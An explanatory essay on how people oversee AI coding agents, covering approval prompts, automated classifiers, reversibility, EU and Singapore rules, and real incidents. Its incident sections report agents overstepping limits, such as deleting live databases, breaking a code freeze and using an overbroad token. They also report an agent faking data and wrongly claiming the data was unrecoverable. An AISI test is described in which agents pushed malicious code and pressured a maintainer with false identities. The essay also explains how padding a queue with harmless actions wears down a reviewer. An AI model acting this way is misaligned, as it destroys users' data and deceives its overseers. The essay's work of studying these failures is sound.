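Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual, though much of the interrupting wasn't about safety. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but the agent may have needed less help. Neither the rise among experienced users nor the fall among staff is enough to show whether oversight got better or worse.

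To find out whether people oversee agents better this way, a researcher would have to plant harmful actions in sessions that people were watching and count how many they stopped in time. Whether they can do so depends partly on how quickly the harm happens. Someone watching an agent work through 10,000 emails can save most of them by stopping it early. But deleting "orders-test-2" takes a single command, and the database is gone by the time the engineer has read the line on the screen. Interruption can help there only if the agent announces the deletion beforehand or something delays it.

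People also have less and less time to watch their agents. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October study of its own workforce. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees who started them, so an employee couldn't watch all of that work as it happened. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the week. Fortin's company sells software for this problem, but the figures are Anthropic's.

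### Shared blind spots, repeated errors and complacency

An automated check may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Both companies use models from the agent's own family, which may well also treat fourteen idle days as proof that a database is unused. Trębacz and colleagues answer that the agent is trying to finish the task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether an action should run. This separation helps with overeagerness, but not when both models lack a relevant fact. The better defence then is a rule that doesn't depend on that fact, like the one about resources the user never named.

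Adding a different reviewer can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues also tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests taken from public examples. The best reviewer wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second reviewer from another developer to agree eliminated that mistake, but the pair refused 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. Users who meet that many refusals are likely to switch the check off.

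The second objection is about scale. Anthropic says auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions generally, while earlier versions limited this to certain plans. A phrase that the classifier wrongly labels as consent in one session could be mislabeled in thousands of others, whereas careless people make mistakes in different places. But a consistent mistake is easier to find and correct. Apollo's attacks led to a change for every user at once, and a company can't correct its users' inattention that way.

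Someone has to look for those mistakes, though, and a count of blocked actions won't reveal them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is effective. It might be, or the blocks might be false alarms. In one of Jing and colleagues' set-ups, a small model failed to give a usable answer in about three-quarters of cases. The software blocked the action in all of those cases, which made the model look very safe.

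Complacency is harder to assess because nobody seems to have measured whether people watch an agent less closely once a classifier is checking it. There is related evidence that experts follow an agent's lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, 86% of the time they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Because the assignment was random, the agent's being right can't explain their agreement. However, the trial tested whether people follow reasonable suggestions, not whether they miss dangerous ones, and it had no condition that would show whether a classifier makes people more trusting.

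Users who were already approving everything without reading it have little vigilance to lose, and the classifier caught far more of Anthropic's planted commands than the paid testers did. People who once read each command carefully could end up worse off. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes personally, but that only helps someone who knows the stakes are high, and the engineer thought the job was about old test servers.

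## When human approval does help

Human approval can still be justified before an agent wires money or deletes a production database, even though Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw and people in more favourable experiments still missed many. If the possible loss is large, even an approver who misses most dangers can be worth asking, and some decisions should be made by a person however accurate the alternative is.

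### Why keep a person near the action

The simplest argument concerns losses that nobody can reverse. Suppose an action has a chance *q* of being harmful, the harm would cost *L*, and the approver's miss rate is *m*. Asking the approver then saves, on average,

*q* × (1 − *m*) × *L*

Suppose one such action in a thousand is harmful and would cost the company €100,000. Approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would save it about €13.60 per prompt. A minute of an engineer's time costs perhaps €1, so the prompt is worth it. If the company could repair the damage for €50, the same prompt would save less than a cent.

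The calculation changes when another check is already in place. The testers refused only 6 of the 1,053 planted commands that the classifier would have allowed, so each prompt added after that classifier would save about €0.57, less than the cost of the minute it takes. If the loss were €1 million, each prompt would save €5.70 and be worthwhile again. This estimate leaves out the cost of wrong refusals and the effect of each prompt on attention to the next, but it shows roughly how large a loss must be to justify a routine prompt.

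Whether a loss is that large depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the action. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort what agents do into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. Some of them are:

| Action | How reversible |
|---|---|
| Draft an email for a person to send | Fully reversible |
| Write a case note or propose a code change | Reversible |
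| Merge code or close a case | Semi-reversible |
| Notify a customer or publish something | Hard to reverse |
| Release a payment | Irreversible |
| File a report with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Change permissions or deploy to production | Irreversible, and increases other risks |

They add that, judged by its actions alone, an unsupervised, read-only agent is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. So even people who want approval for payments don't assume the click makes the payment safe.

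A person may also object to something nobody thought to forbid. Permissions cover only the cases their author foresaw, and a classifier's output depends only on the input it receives. If a colleague mentioned over lunch that she had started using "orders-test-2", the engineer would know something that no log or policy contained.

Some decisions also need a person's authority. Even if an agent correctly predicts that a patient would agree to share their medical records, it still needs the patient's consent. Somebody also has to answer for the decision afterwards. But people can give authority in advance, so this requirement justifies fewer prompts than it may seem to. A manager who lets an agent spend up to €500 on supplies has already approved a €40 supply order, so the agent needs to ask only about purchases that the permission doesn't clearly cover.

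### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a person stopped an agent from doing something its operators had not foreseen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

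In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the case is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents believed they were still in an exercise. But the case does support the argument about unforeseen harm. AISI had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people. It had not specifically told them not to, and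 its monitoring was not built to watch the tests as they ran. The maintainer was able to turn down a bad piece of code without that foresight, instruction or monitoring.

The maintainer was in a much better position than someone answering an approval prompt. The code came from a stranger, which gave the maintainer reason to be suspicious, whereas our engineer had asked the agent for help. Maintainers also routinely reject proposed changes, and they can read the code before deciding. We can't estimate a miss rate from one refusal, because nobody knows how many maintainers would have accepted the same change.

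AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and that a more capable agent might get past such vigilance. Its main remedies, none of which involves adding approvers, are tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

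According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference may mean that people review an agent's work carefully when it asks them about the right thing, but there are other possible explanations.

Plans may be easier to judge. A plan states in ordinary language what the agent intends to do and why, while a permission request may show one line of shell script. If this is the reason, people should also catch dangerous steps more often in plans than in permission requests.

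Another possibility is that plans are wrong more often, because each covers many actions. Suppose users object to 3% of actions, whether they see them singly or in a plan, and reject any plan containing at least one action they object to. They would then reject a plan of *n* actions with probability

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 39% at about 16 actions, which is a modest coding task. Users could therefore judge plans no more carefully than permission requests and still produce the entire gap. The calculation is only illustrative, because objections within a plan are surely not independent and people don't imagine every command when they read a plan.

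Many rejections are probably a matter of taste, such as when a user wants a different library or a smaller change. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started, while refusing a command partway through a job may leave it half done. People are also more likely to have an opinion about how to restructure a program than about whether an agent should list a folder's contents.

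A researcher could separate these explanations by planting the same harmful step in a plan for half the users and in a permission request for the other half, then comparing how many in each group refuse it and asking them why. Without such a test, the 39% is a reason to show people plans, since they evidently correct them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful steps.

### What a useful approval needs

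Approval looks worthwhile in experiments and practices that share several features. One is that requests are rare. The testers who had already answered many prompts refused fewer of the dangerous commands. Asking only about irreversible actions would help, although a person who supervises twenty agents will still get about twenty times as many requests as a person who supervises one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures expected from groups of agents.

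The approver also has to know the subject. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed far more of them than beginners did. For the database, the approver needs to know what the company uses it for, so someone who runs the invoicing would be a better choice than a stronger programmer.

Ideally the approver is not the person waiting for the job to finish. Banks commonly require a second employee to release a large payment that the first has prepared. In the auditor experiment, participants with the most informative prompts missed 24% of unsafe actions. Two such approvers would both miss only 6% if their mistakes were unrelated. Under the same assumption, two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would still both miss 75%. Both figures are optimistic, because approvers who see the same prompt tend to make the same mistakes, and searching in pairs didn't help in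 Wolfe and colleagues' experiments on rare targets. A second approver probably helps most when the two decide separately and the second knows something the first doesn't.

Evidence that comes only from the agent can make an approver more confident in a mistake, as the green ticks in Magentic-UI seem to have done. An independent check gives the approver something to compare with the agent's account. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user was asked what to do next only after the classifier blocked this. Such questions are rare, and the block itself is a sign to the user that something may be wrong.

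Approvers also need time, and an agent that sits idle until they answer puts pressure on them. The self-driving car company Nuro avoids some of this pressure by running research agents overnight and having people review the finished code changes in the morning. This is still approval before the point of action, because the code affects nobody until someone merges it. Reviewing finished work doesn't guarantee careful review, however. Each week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes after human review, according to Hsu and colleagues, but that figure alone doesn't show how closely anybody reads them. Extra time may also not help much if danger is very rare, since slowing people down was another of the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues.

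Finally, refusing must be no harder on the approver than approving. Many industrial sites let any worker stop a job they consider unsafe and promise not to punish them for it. An engineer who refuses an agent's request usually has more work immediately, because the task stalls and they have to explain what they want instead, while approving causes them no trouble until something breaks. A manager who complains about delays makes this imbalance worse, but the agent's builder can reduce it by offering an easy alternative to refusal, such as switching the database off for a month.

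These features come from separate studies and workplaces, and nobody seems to have tested them together on people who approve agents' actions. But they might have saved the database. Suppose the agent had sent one question that week to somebody in finance, with a year of connection records from the cloud provider and no deadline. The records would have shown a connection on the first of every month, and that person would probably have guessed why.

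### Testing the approver

A company that sets up approval this way still has to find out whether it works. Hsu and colleagues propose a method for banks to check this, as part of a wider scheme for describing an agent's reliability that includes five tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

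An agent belongs in T3 rather than T2 if the approval log shows people accepting everything by reflex, even if the bank has turned prompts on. This rule is sensible because it requires the bank to demonstrate human review. Hsu and colleagues also argue that a fully automatic system with a tested way of failing safely may be safer than one whose human fallback is unreliable.

They suggest looking at four kinds of record:

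- How long people take to approve. A median of two seconds, against at least 16 in the auditor experiment, would suggest that nobody is reading, but a long delay may only mean that the approver was at lunch.
- How often they edit a proposal. An approver who changes the amount on a payment has almost certainly read it.
- How often they reject one. A rate of zero over thousands of prompts is suspicious if some proposals are known to have been bad, and otherwise says little.
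- Whether the prompt named the resource at stake. If it didn't, careful reading may not have helped.

Any of these could mislead. For example, a company that wants to look careful could tell its approvers to wait thirty seconds and reject one request in fifty. Hsu and colleagues therefore also suggest planting proposals that contain important errors but can do no harm, because the software intercepts them.

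The company in our example might create a dummy database called "payroll-live", give it a record of recent connections, and have the software propose deleting it during an ordinary clean-up. The approver would see a normal prompt. If they approved, the software would log a miss and delete nothing. The log would also have to record the same person's false alarms. The approver must be able to find the connection record, because otherwise a miss wouldn't show whether they had checked carefully.

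An approver who catches 18 of 20 planted proposals has an observed catch rate of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. At one planted proposal a week, even that rough estimate for one person takes 20 weeks, so a company would do better to pool results across approvers at first. Planting more often gives a quicker answer and may counter the rare-target effect, but it makes the test less like ordinary work. The company should also vary the errors it plants.

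Approvers should know that such tests exist, if only because secret ones are likely to cause resentment. But an approver who knows about them may recognise an odd proposal as a test, approve it on the assumption that it can't do damage, and then do the same with a real one. Airport screening provides a precedent, but Hsu and colleagues present their version in a working draft and report no results from it.

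### What the law requires

Approval may also be a legal matter. The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in its current form. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for biometric identification. A coding agent that tidies a cloud account would probably fall outside it. For systems it does cover, the supplier must make it possible for the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

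- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

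An approval prompt alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14. It lets a person refuse a proposed action, which meets part of the requirement that people be able to override the system. But it doesn't teach them the system's limits, help them notice anomalies between prompts, or let them stop an agent that is already running. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room, so prompts, training and a stop button might be enough for a simple system that rarely acts. No court could have settled this yet, because the duties aren't in force.

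Article 14 also does not generally require anyone to approve individual actions. The exception is remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The duty on automation bias offers less protection than it appears to, since people in the silent-defect experiment left most of the defects in place despite a warning. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no figure for how many mistakes they must catch. A company could use planted tests to show that its overseers meet the standard.

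Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its guidance specifically for agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the view that people can't continuously oversee every agent once a company has many of them. It compares with the EU rule as follows:

| | Article 14 | IMDA framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, applying from December 2027 | Guidance, published in its current version in May 2026 |
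| Systems covered | High-risk AI | AI agents |
| Where a person approves | Remote biometric identification, with two people | Significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Checking the overseers | No specific measure | Regular audits, including override rates and response times |

IMDA also advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, before they decide where to require human approval. It describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to observing without approving. At one level, the agent works alone and asks for approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database. A company that followed this advice would skip the dozen harmless prompts and ask our engineer only about "orders-test-2".

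## Where to place oversight over the course of an incident

An engineer who spends an hour answering approval prompts can't spend that hour narrowing the agent's credentials or checking that last night's backup works. *Oversight Has a Capacity* therefore treats oversight partly as a budgeting problem. An organisation has to decide where its limited human attention will do the most good, as well as which actions are risky. A real incident is more useful here than the invented database because the people involved have described what each side did and what changed.

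### The Replit deletion, from design to recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database. He had in effect asked for last-moment approval. He had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and repeated it in capital letters. No software enforced either instruction. Two days after posting about the deletion, Lemkin complained that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

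Somebody could have prevented or limited the damage at each of the seven control points:

| Control point | What could have helped | Who could have done it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate databases for testing and live use | Replit | Every app now has both |
| Permissions | Read-only access to live data | Replit | The agent can't modify the live database |
| The plan | A mode for discussion without changes | Replit | Replit added one |
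| Monitoring | Pausing once the agent had started inventing data | Lemkin | SaaStr still listed monitoring as missing |
| Approval prompt | Software that held every change during the freeze | Replit | Users approve database changes before they go live |
| Detection | An alert when the records disappeared | Replit or Lemkin | Not among the announced changes |
| Recovery | Looking up rollback in the documentation | Lemkin | Easier restores, and the agent can read the documentation |

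The design mattered most, because the test and live versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin's team had never imagined this, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Only Replit could change the design for every customer at once, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the separation of the test and live databases within days.

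A real approval prompt might also have worked, because any change proposed during a freeze is unexpected. The approver would have had a reason to be suspicious, unlike our engineer, who had asked for deletions. Lemkin could perhaps have stopped earlier too, since he had already spent a day complaining that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. But that is easier to see in hindsight, and he was getting a lot of useful work out of the agent at the time.

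The deletion did less damage than it first seemed to. The agent reported that it had destroyed every version of the database, and Lemkin at first believed it, but the rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Masad explained in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* that the agent had no access to the right internal documents. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim and check it himself. Companies should therefore keep recovery instructions where people can find them without asking the agent that caused the problem.

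Most of this account comes from Lemkin and his company, although Masad confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. It is less clear why the agent did it. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

Replit's new design still relies on approval in one place, when the user publishes the app. Replit's *Development and production* explains that the agent can restructure the test database, and publishing then applies the same changes to the live one. If the agent removes a column that holds customers' addresses, publishing could remove the real addresses. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. This prompt is much better than one in the middle of a session because it comes once per release and the user can see the consequences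 first. However, if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in that column is lost.

### Noticing the damage and undoing it

A second deletion shows how much depends on recovery. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) that a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. The cloud company Railway hosted the database. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token worked for the whole account, which was far more access than the job needed.

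Railway's dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The agent instead sent its command to Railway's API, the interface for other software, which deleted the volume immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters and had recovered the data about two days after the founder's public complaint. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

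Delayed deletion, backups and undo do slightly different jobs:

- Delayed deletion makes something unavailable now and erases it later. Nothing is lost if somebody objects in time.
- A backup is a separate copy. If the company takes one every midnight, a deletion at noon costs it twelve hours of new data.
- Undo returns a system to an earlier state. Neon, whose technology powered Replit's rollback, describes restoring the code and the database together from the same checkpoint.

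When an action is reversible, all of these recovery methods have a large advantage over a warning. A warning helps only if someone can predict the harm from the little that the prompt shows, while recovery only requires someone to notice the harm, usually with better evidence. Our engineer couldn't have learned about the invoices from the delete command, but the problem is obvious once the invoicing program fails. Recovery also works for mistakes that nobody foresaw or that every earlier check missed.

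The delay only helps if the company notices the mistake before it ends. With a 48-hour delay, a database deleted on the 10th would be gone more than two weeks before the invoices failed. Even thirty days may not be enough. If the agent switched off "orders-test-2" on the evening of 1 January, just after the invoicing program had run, the cloud provider would erase it on the evening of 31 January, a day before the program needed it again. Thirty-five days would be safer, but the company would pay for storage in the meantime, which would reduce the savings from the clean-up.

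The database also has to be unavailable during the delay. If the invoicing program can still read it, nobody will find out that it's still needed until the provider permanently erases it. Administrators use the term "scream test" for switching something off to see who complains. Replit disables access to a removed live database, then keeps the data for seven days.

Backups can also fail. An agent that can delete both the data and its backups with the same credentials may delete them together, and a backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete. Recovery procedures also change. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint no longer affects the live database, which has its own restore tool, so someone who remembered only that rollback had restored Lemkin's data would now try the wrong tool.

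A stop mechanism limits the damage from a long series of actions, but not from a deletion that takes nine seconds. It has to work outside the model, such as by ending the program or revoking its credentials, because an agent may ignore a request to stop, as Lemkin's did. Stopping an agent can also leave a job half finished, so someone may have to clean up the partial work.

Incident review is the slowest of these controls, but it is the one that improves the others. On 13 April 2026, less than two weeks before the PocketOS case became public, a Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer's accident had exposed the design flaw and the reply described it accurately, but the thread was closed with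 the flaw still there. If Railway had investigated this as an incident, it might have fixed the API before the agent used it, though that is a lot to ask of a support desk.

Anthropic responded more thoroughly after its models broke into systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them, and kept some closed until people could review them by hand. That much delay would be excessive for a deleted folder, and few companies would accept it.

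Recovery is much less effective once data or money has left the company. A backup restores the company's copy of a customer list but doesn't remove the copy in a stranger's inbox. A bank can ask for a payment back, but the recipient may already have spent it. Reid and colleagues similarly point out that when agents deal with other organisations, a company can act alone on the systems it governs but needs other people's cooperation beyond them.

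Some leaks can be partly reversed. In one internal incident Anthropic lists, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster. The company can cancel a token, unlike a customer's medical history. Canceling the token makes every copy useless but doesn't undo whatever someone has already done with it.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

A rough calculation shows what different controls might achieve together. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If a person approves every action and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did, then

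10 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 8.6

dangerous actions go ahead. Now suppose an automatic check with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate replaces the person. About 1.7 dangerous actions go ahead, and the check raises

10 × 0.83 + 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 48

alerts, of which about 8 are real. Finally, suppose the company writes a permission that makes half of the dangerous actions impossible without blocking any harmless ones.

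| Control | Dangerous actions that run | Prompts or alerts | Real dangers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 8.6 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Automatic check | 1.7 | 48 | 8 |
| Permission, then person | 4.3 | 9,995 | 5 |
| Permission, then automatic check | 0.9 | 44 | 4 |

The person in the top row would need almost 28 hours at ten seconds per prompt. The 8.6 is probably too low as well, since the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after fifty prompts. The permission halves the danger under either check and requires nobody's attention once it is in place. But it also reduces the share of alerts that are real from about one in six to about one in eleven, so whoever reads them has more reason to assume that the next one is false.

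These rates come from different studies, and the real overreach behind the 17% may be harder to recognise than the blatant commands the testers saw. The table is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for a particular company.

It also assumes that the controls fail independently. If the permission removes five obvious dangers that the automatic check would have caught anyway, the company gains nothing and 1.7 dangerous actions still go ahead, whereas none go ahead if it removes the ones the check misses. The best permission to add is therefore one that covers the kinds of action the check tends to miss, such as deletions that a vague request seems to authorise. A company can find those only by examining what its check has missed.

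### How often to check, and how much

People can also check an agent's progress at intervals during a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model how often people should check. They watched eight people use agents and found a common routine. People confirm whether the result looks right and, if it doesn't, diagnose where the error began, correct the agent and wait while it redoes the work. Frequent checks add to the time spent confirming results, while infrequent ones leave more steps to search and redo after an error.

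For one stretch of work, from the last verified step to the next check, the model adds up:

expected time = confirmation + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (diagnosis + correction + redoing) + expected time for what remains

The sum covers every step in the stretch. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise this sum.

In their five-step example, the agent gets the steps right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and any error spoils everything after it. The chance that all five succeed is

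0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.32

A user who checks only at the end will therefore have to look for an error about two times in three. If the error was in the first step, the agent has to redo all five steps. If the user had checked right after that step, the agent would have had to redo only that step.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265 (13.54% less), and 39 of the 48 people preferred having the checks. Almost all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, intermediate checks made the task take 4.5% longer.

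The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every task in the comparison contained an error, but at the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of such tasks would have none. On those tasks, the extra checks would only take time. More reliable agents need even fewer checks.

The model also minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo any mistake. The user checks each step after it has run, so a deleted database would count as one more step to repeat. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest adding money and risk to the costs and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. They also assume that a user who checks will recognise an error, although participants in their own eight-person study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials.

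Emre Turan's model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* concentrates on that last assumption. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

where *l* is the number of reviews done so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions at the fiftieth, and a fifth from the sixty-fifth onwards.

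Turan tested this simulated reviewer on 125 agent actions that he had labelled himself, with an AI model deciding which to send for review. At the best setting, the model sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this by adding harmless actions ahead of a malicious one. If a guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action placed behind 50 harmless ones has a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends 26%, the chance stays at zero until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

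This is a simulation, and its main result follows from its assumption that the reviewer becomes less reliable with every review. Under that assumption, reviewing more actions eventually does more harm than good. The numbers also match real people poorly. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, while Turan's simulated reviewer catches all of them at that stage. Two-thirds of the simulation's 125 actions were also dangerous, far more than an ordinary approver sees.

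The order of reviews also matters. In this model, an unnecessary review does harm by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, extra reviews at the end would never do harm. A reviewer can sort a queue of finished changes this way in the morning, but can't sort approval prompts, because they arrive as the agent works.

### A rule for dividing the effort

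The controls act on different parts of the same expected loss:

expected loss = *d* × *m* × (1 − *u*) × *L*

Here *d* is the number of dangerous actions the agent could carry out, *m* the share the checks miss, *u* the share of the damage the company can undo, and *L* the average damage from one action. Permission limits reduce *d*, spending caps reduce *L*, monitors and approvers reduce *m*, and backups and delays raise *u*. With 10 dangerous actions, a 17% miss rate, and €10,000 of damage per action, 80% of it recoverable, the expected loss is €3,400. Halving the miss rate would save €1,700, and so would raising the recoverable share to 90%. The company should choose the cheaper option, which may well be testing its backups rather than building a better classifier.

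Few companies will know these numbers, so a rule based on foreseeability, reversibility and severity is more practical:

1. If someone can foresee a harmful action and the task doesn't need it, make it impossible through design or permissions.
2. If the task needs the action and the company can undo it, let the agent proceed. Spend the effort on noticing mistakes and reversing them.
3. If the company can't undo the action, try to make it reversible, for example with a delay or a draft. If that doesn't work, use an automatic check for minor harms and add a well-informed human approver for severe ones.
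4. For harms that nobody can foresee, use broad limits such as sandboxes and spending caps, and monitor the run. After an incident, review what happened so that the harm becomes foreseeable next time.

Nobody has tested this rule as a whole, but it gives sensible results in the cases so far. A clean-up agent doesn't need to delete databases, so the company should remove that power. Lemkin's agent didn't need write access to live data either. An agent that pays suppliers does need to send money, so somebody should approve the large payments.

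The rule works less well for an agent that sets prices for an online shop. Suppose it changes 500 prices every night. The job requires this, and anyone can change a price back in seconds, so under the rule the shop lets the agent proceed. One Friday night the agent misreads a supplier's file and sets every price at a tenth of what it should be. By Monday morning, customers have placed 300 orders.

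The shop can correct the prices, but it has to either honour the orders at a loss or cancel them and annoy 300 people. Restoring the whole database to Friday evening would be worse, because on a service like Replit a restore replaces the live data and would also erase every genuine order from the weekend. The price change was reversible on Friday night but only partly reversible once customers had relied on it.

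The shop could instead judge reversibility by when someone is likely to notice, which here is Monday. The price changes would then count as hard to undo, and someone might have to approve 500 prices a night, nearly all of them correct. That person would soon stop reading them. It would be better to hold only changes of more than, say, 20% for review. This would catch the misread file and might send the approver three prices on a normal night. It would also delay a legitimate clearance sale, and it works only if someone thought about pricing mistakes before the first one happened.
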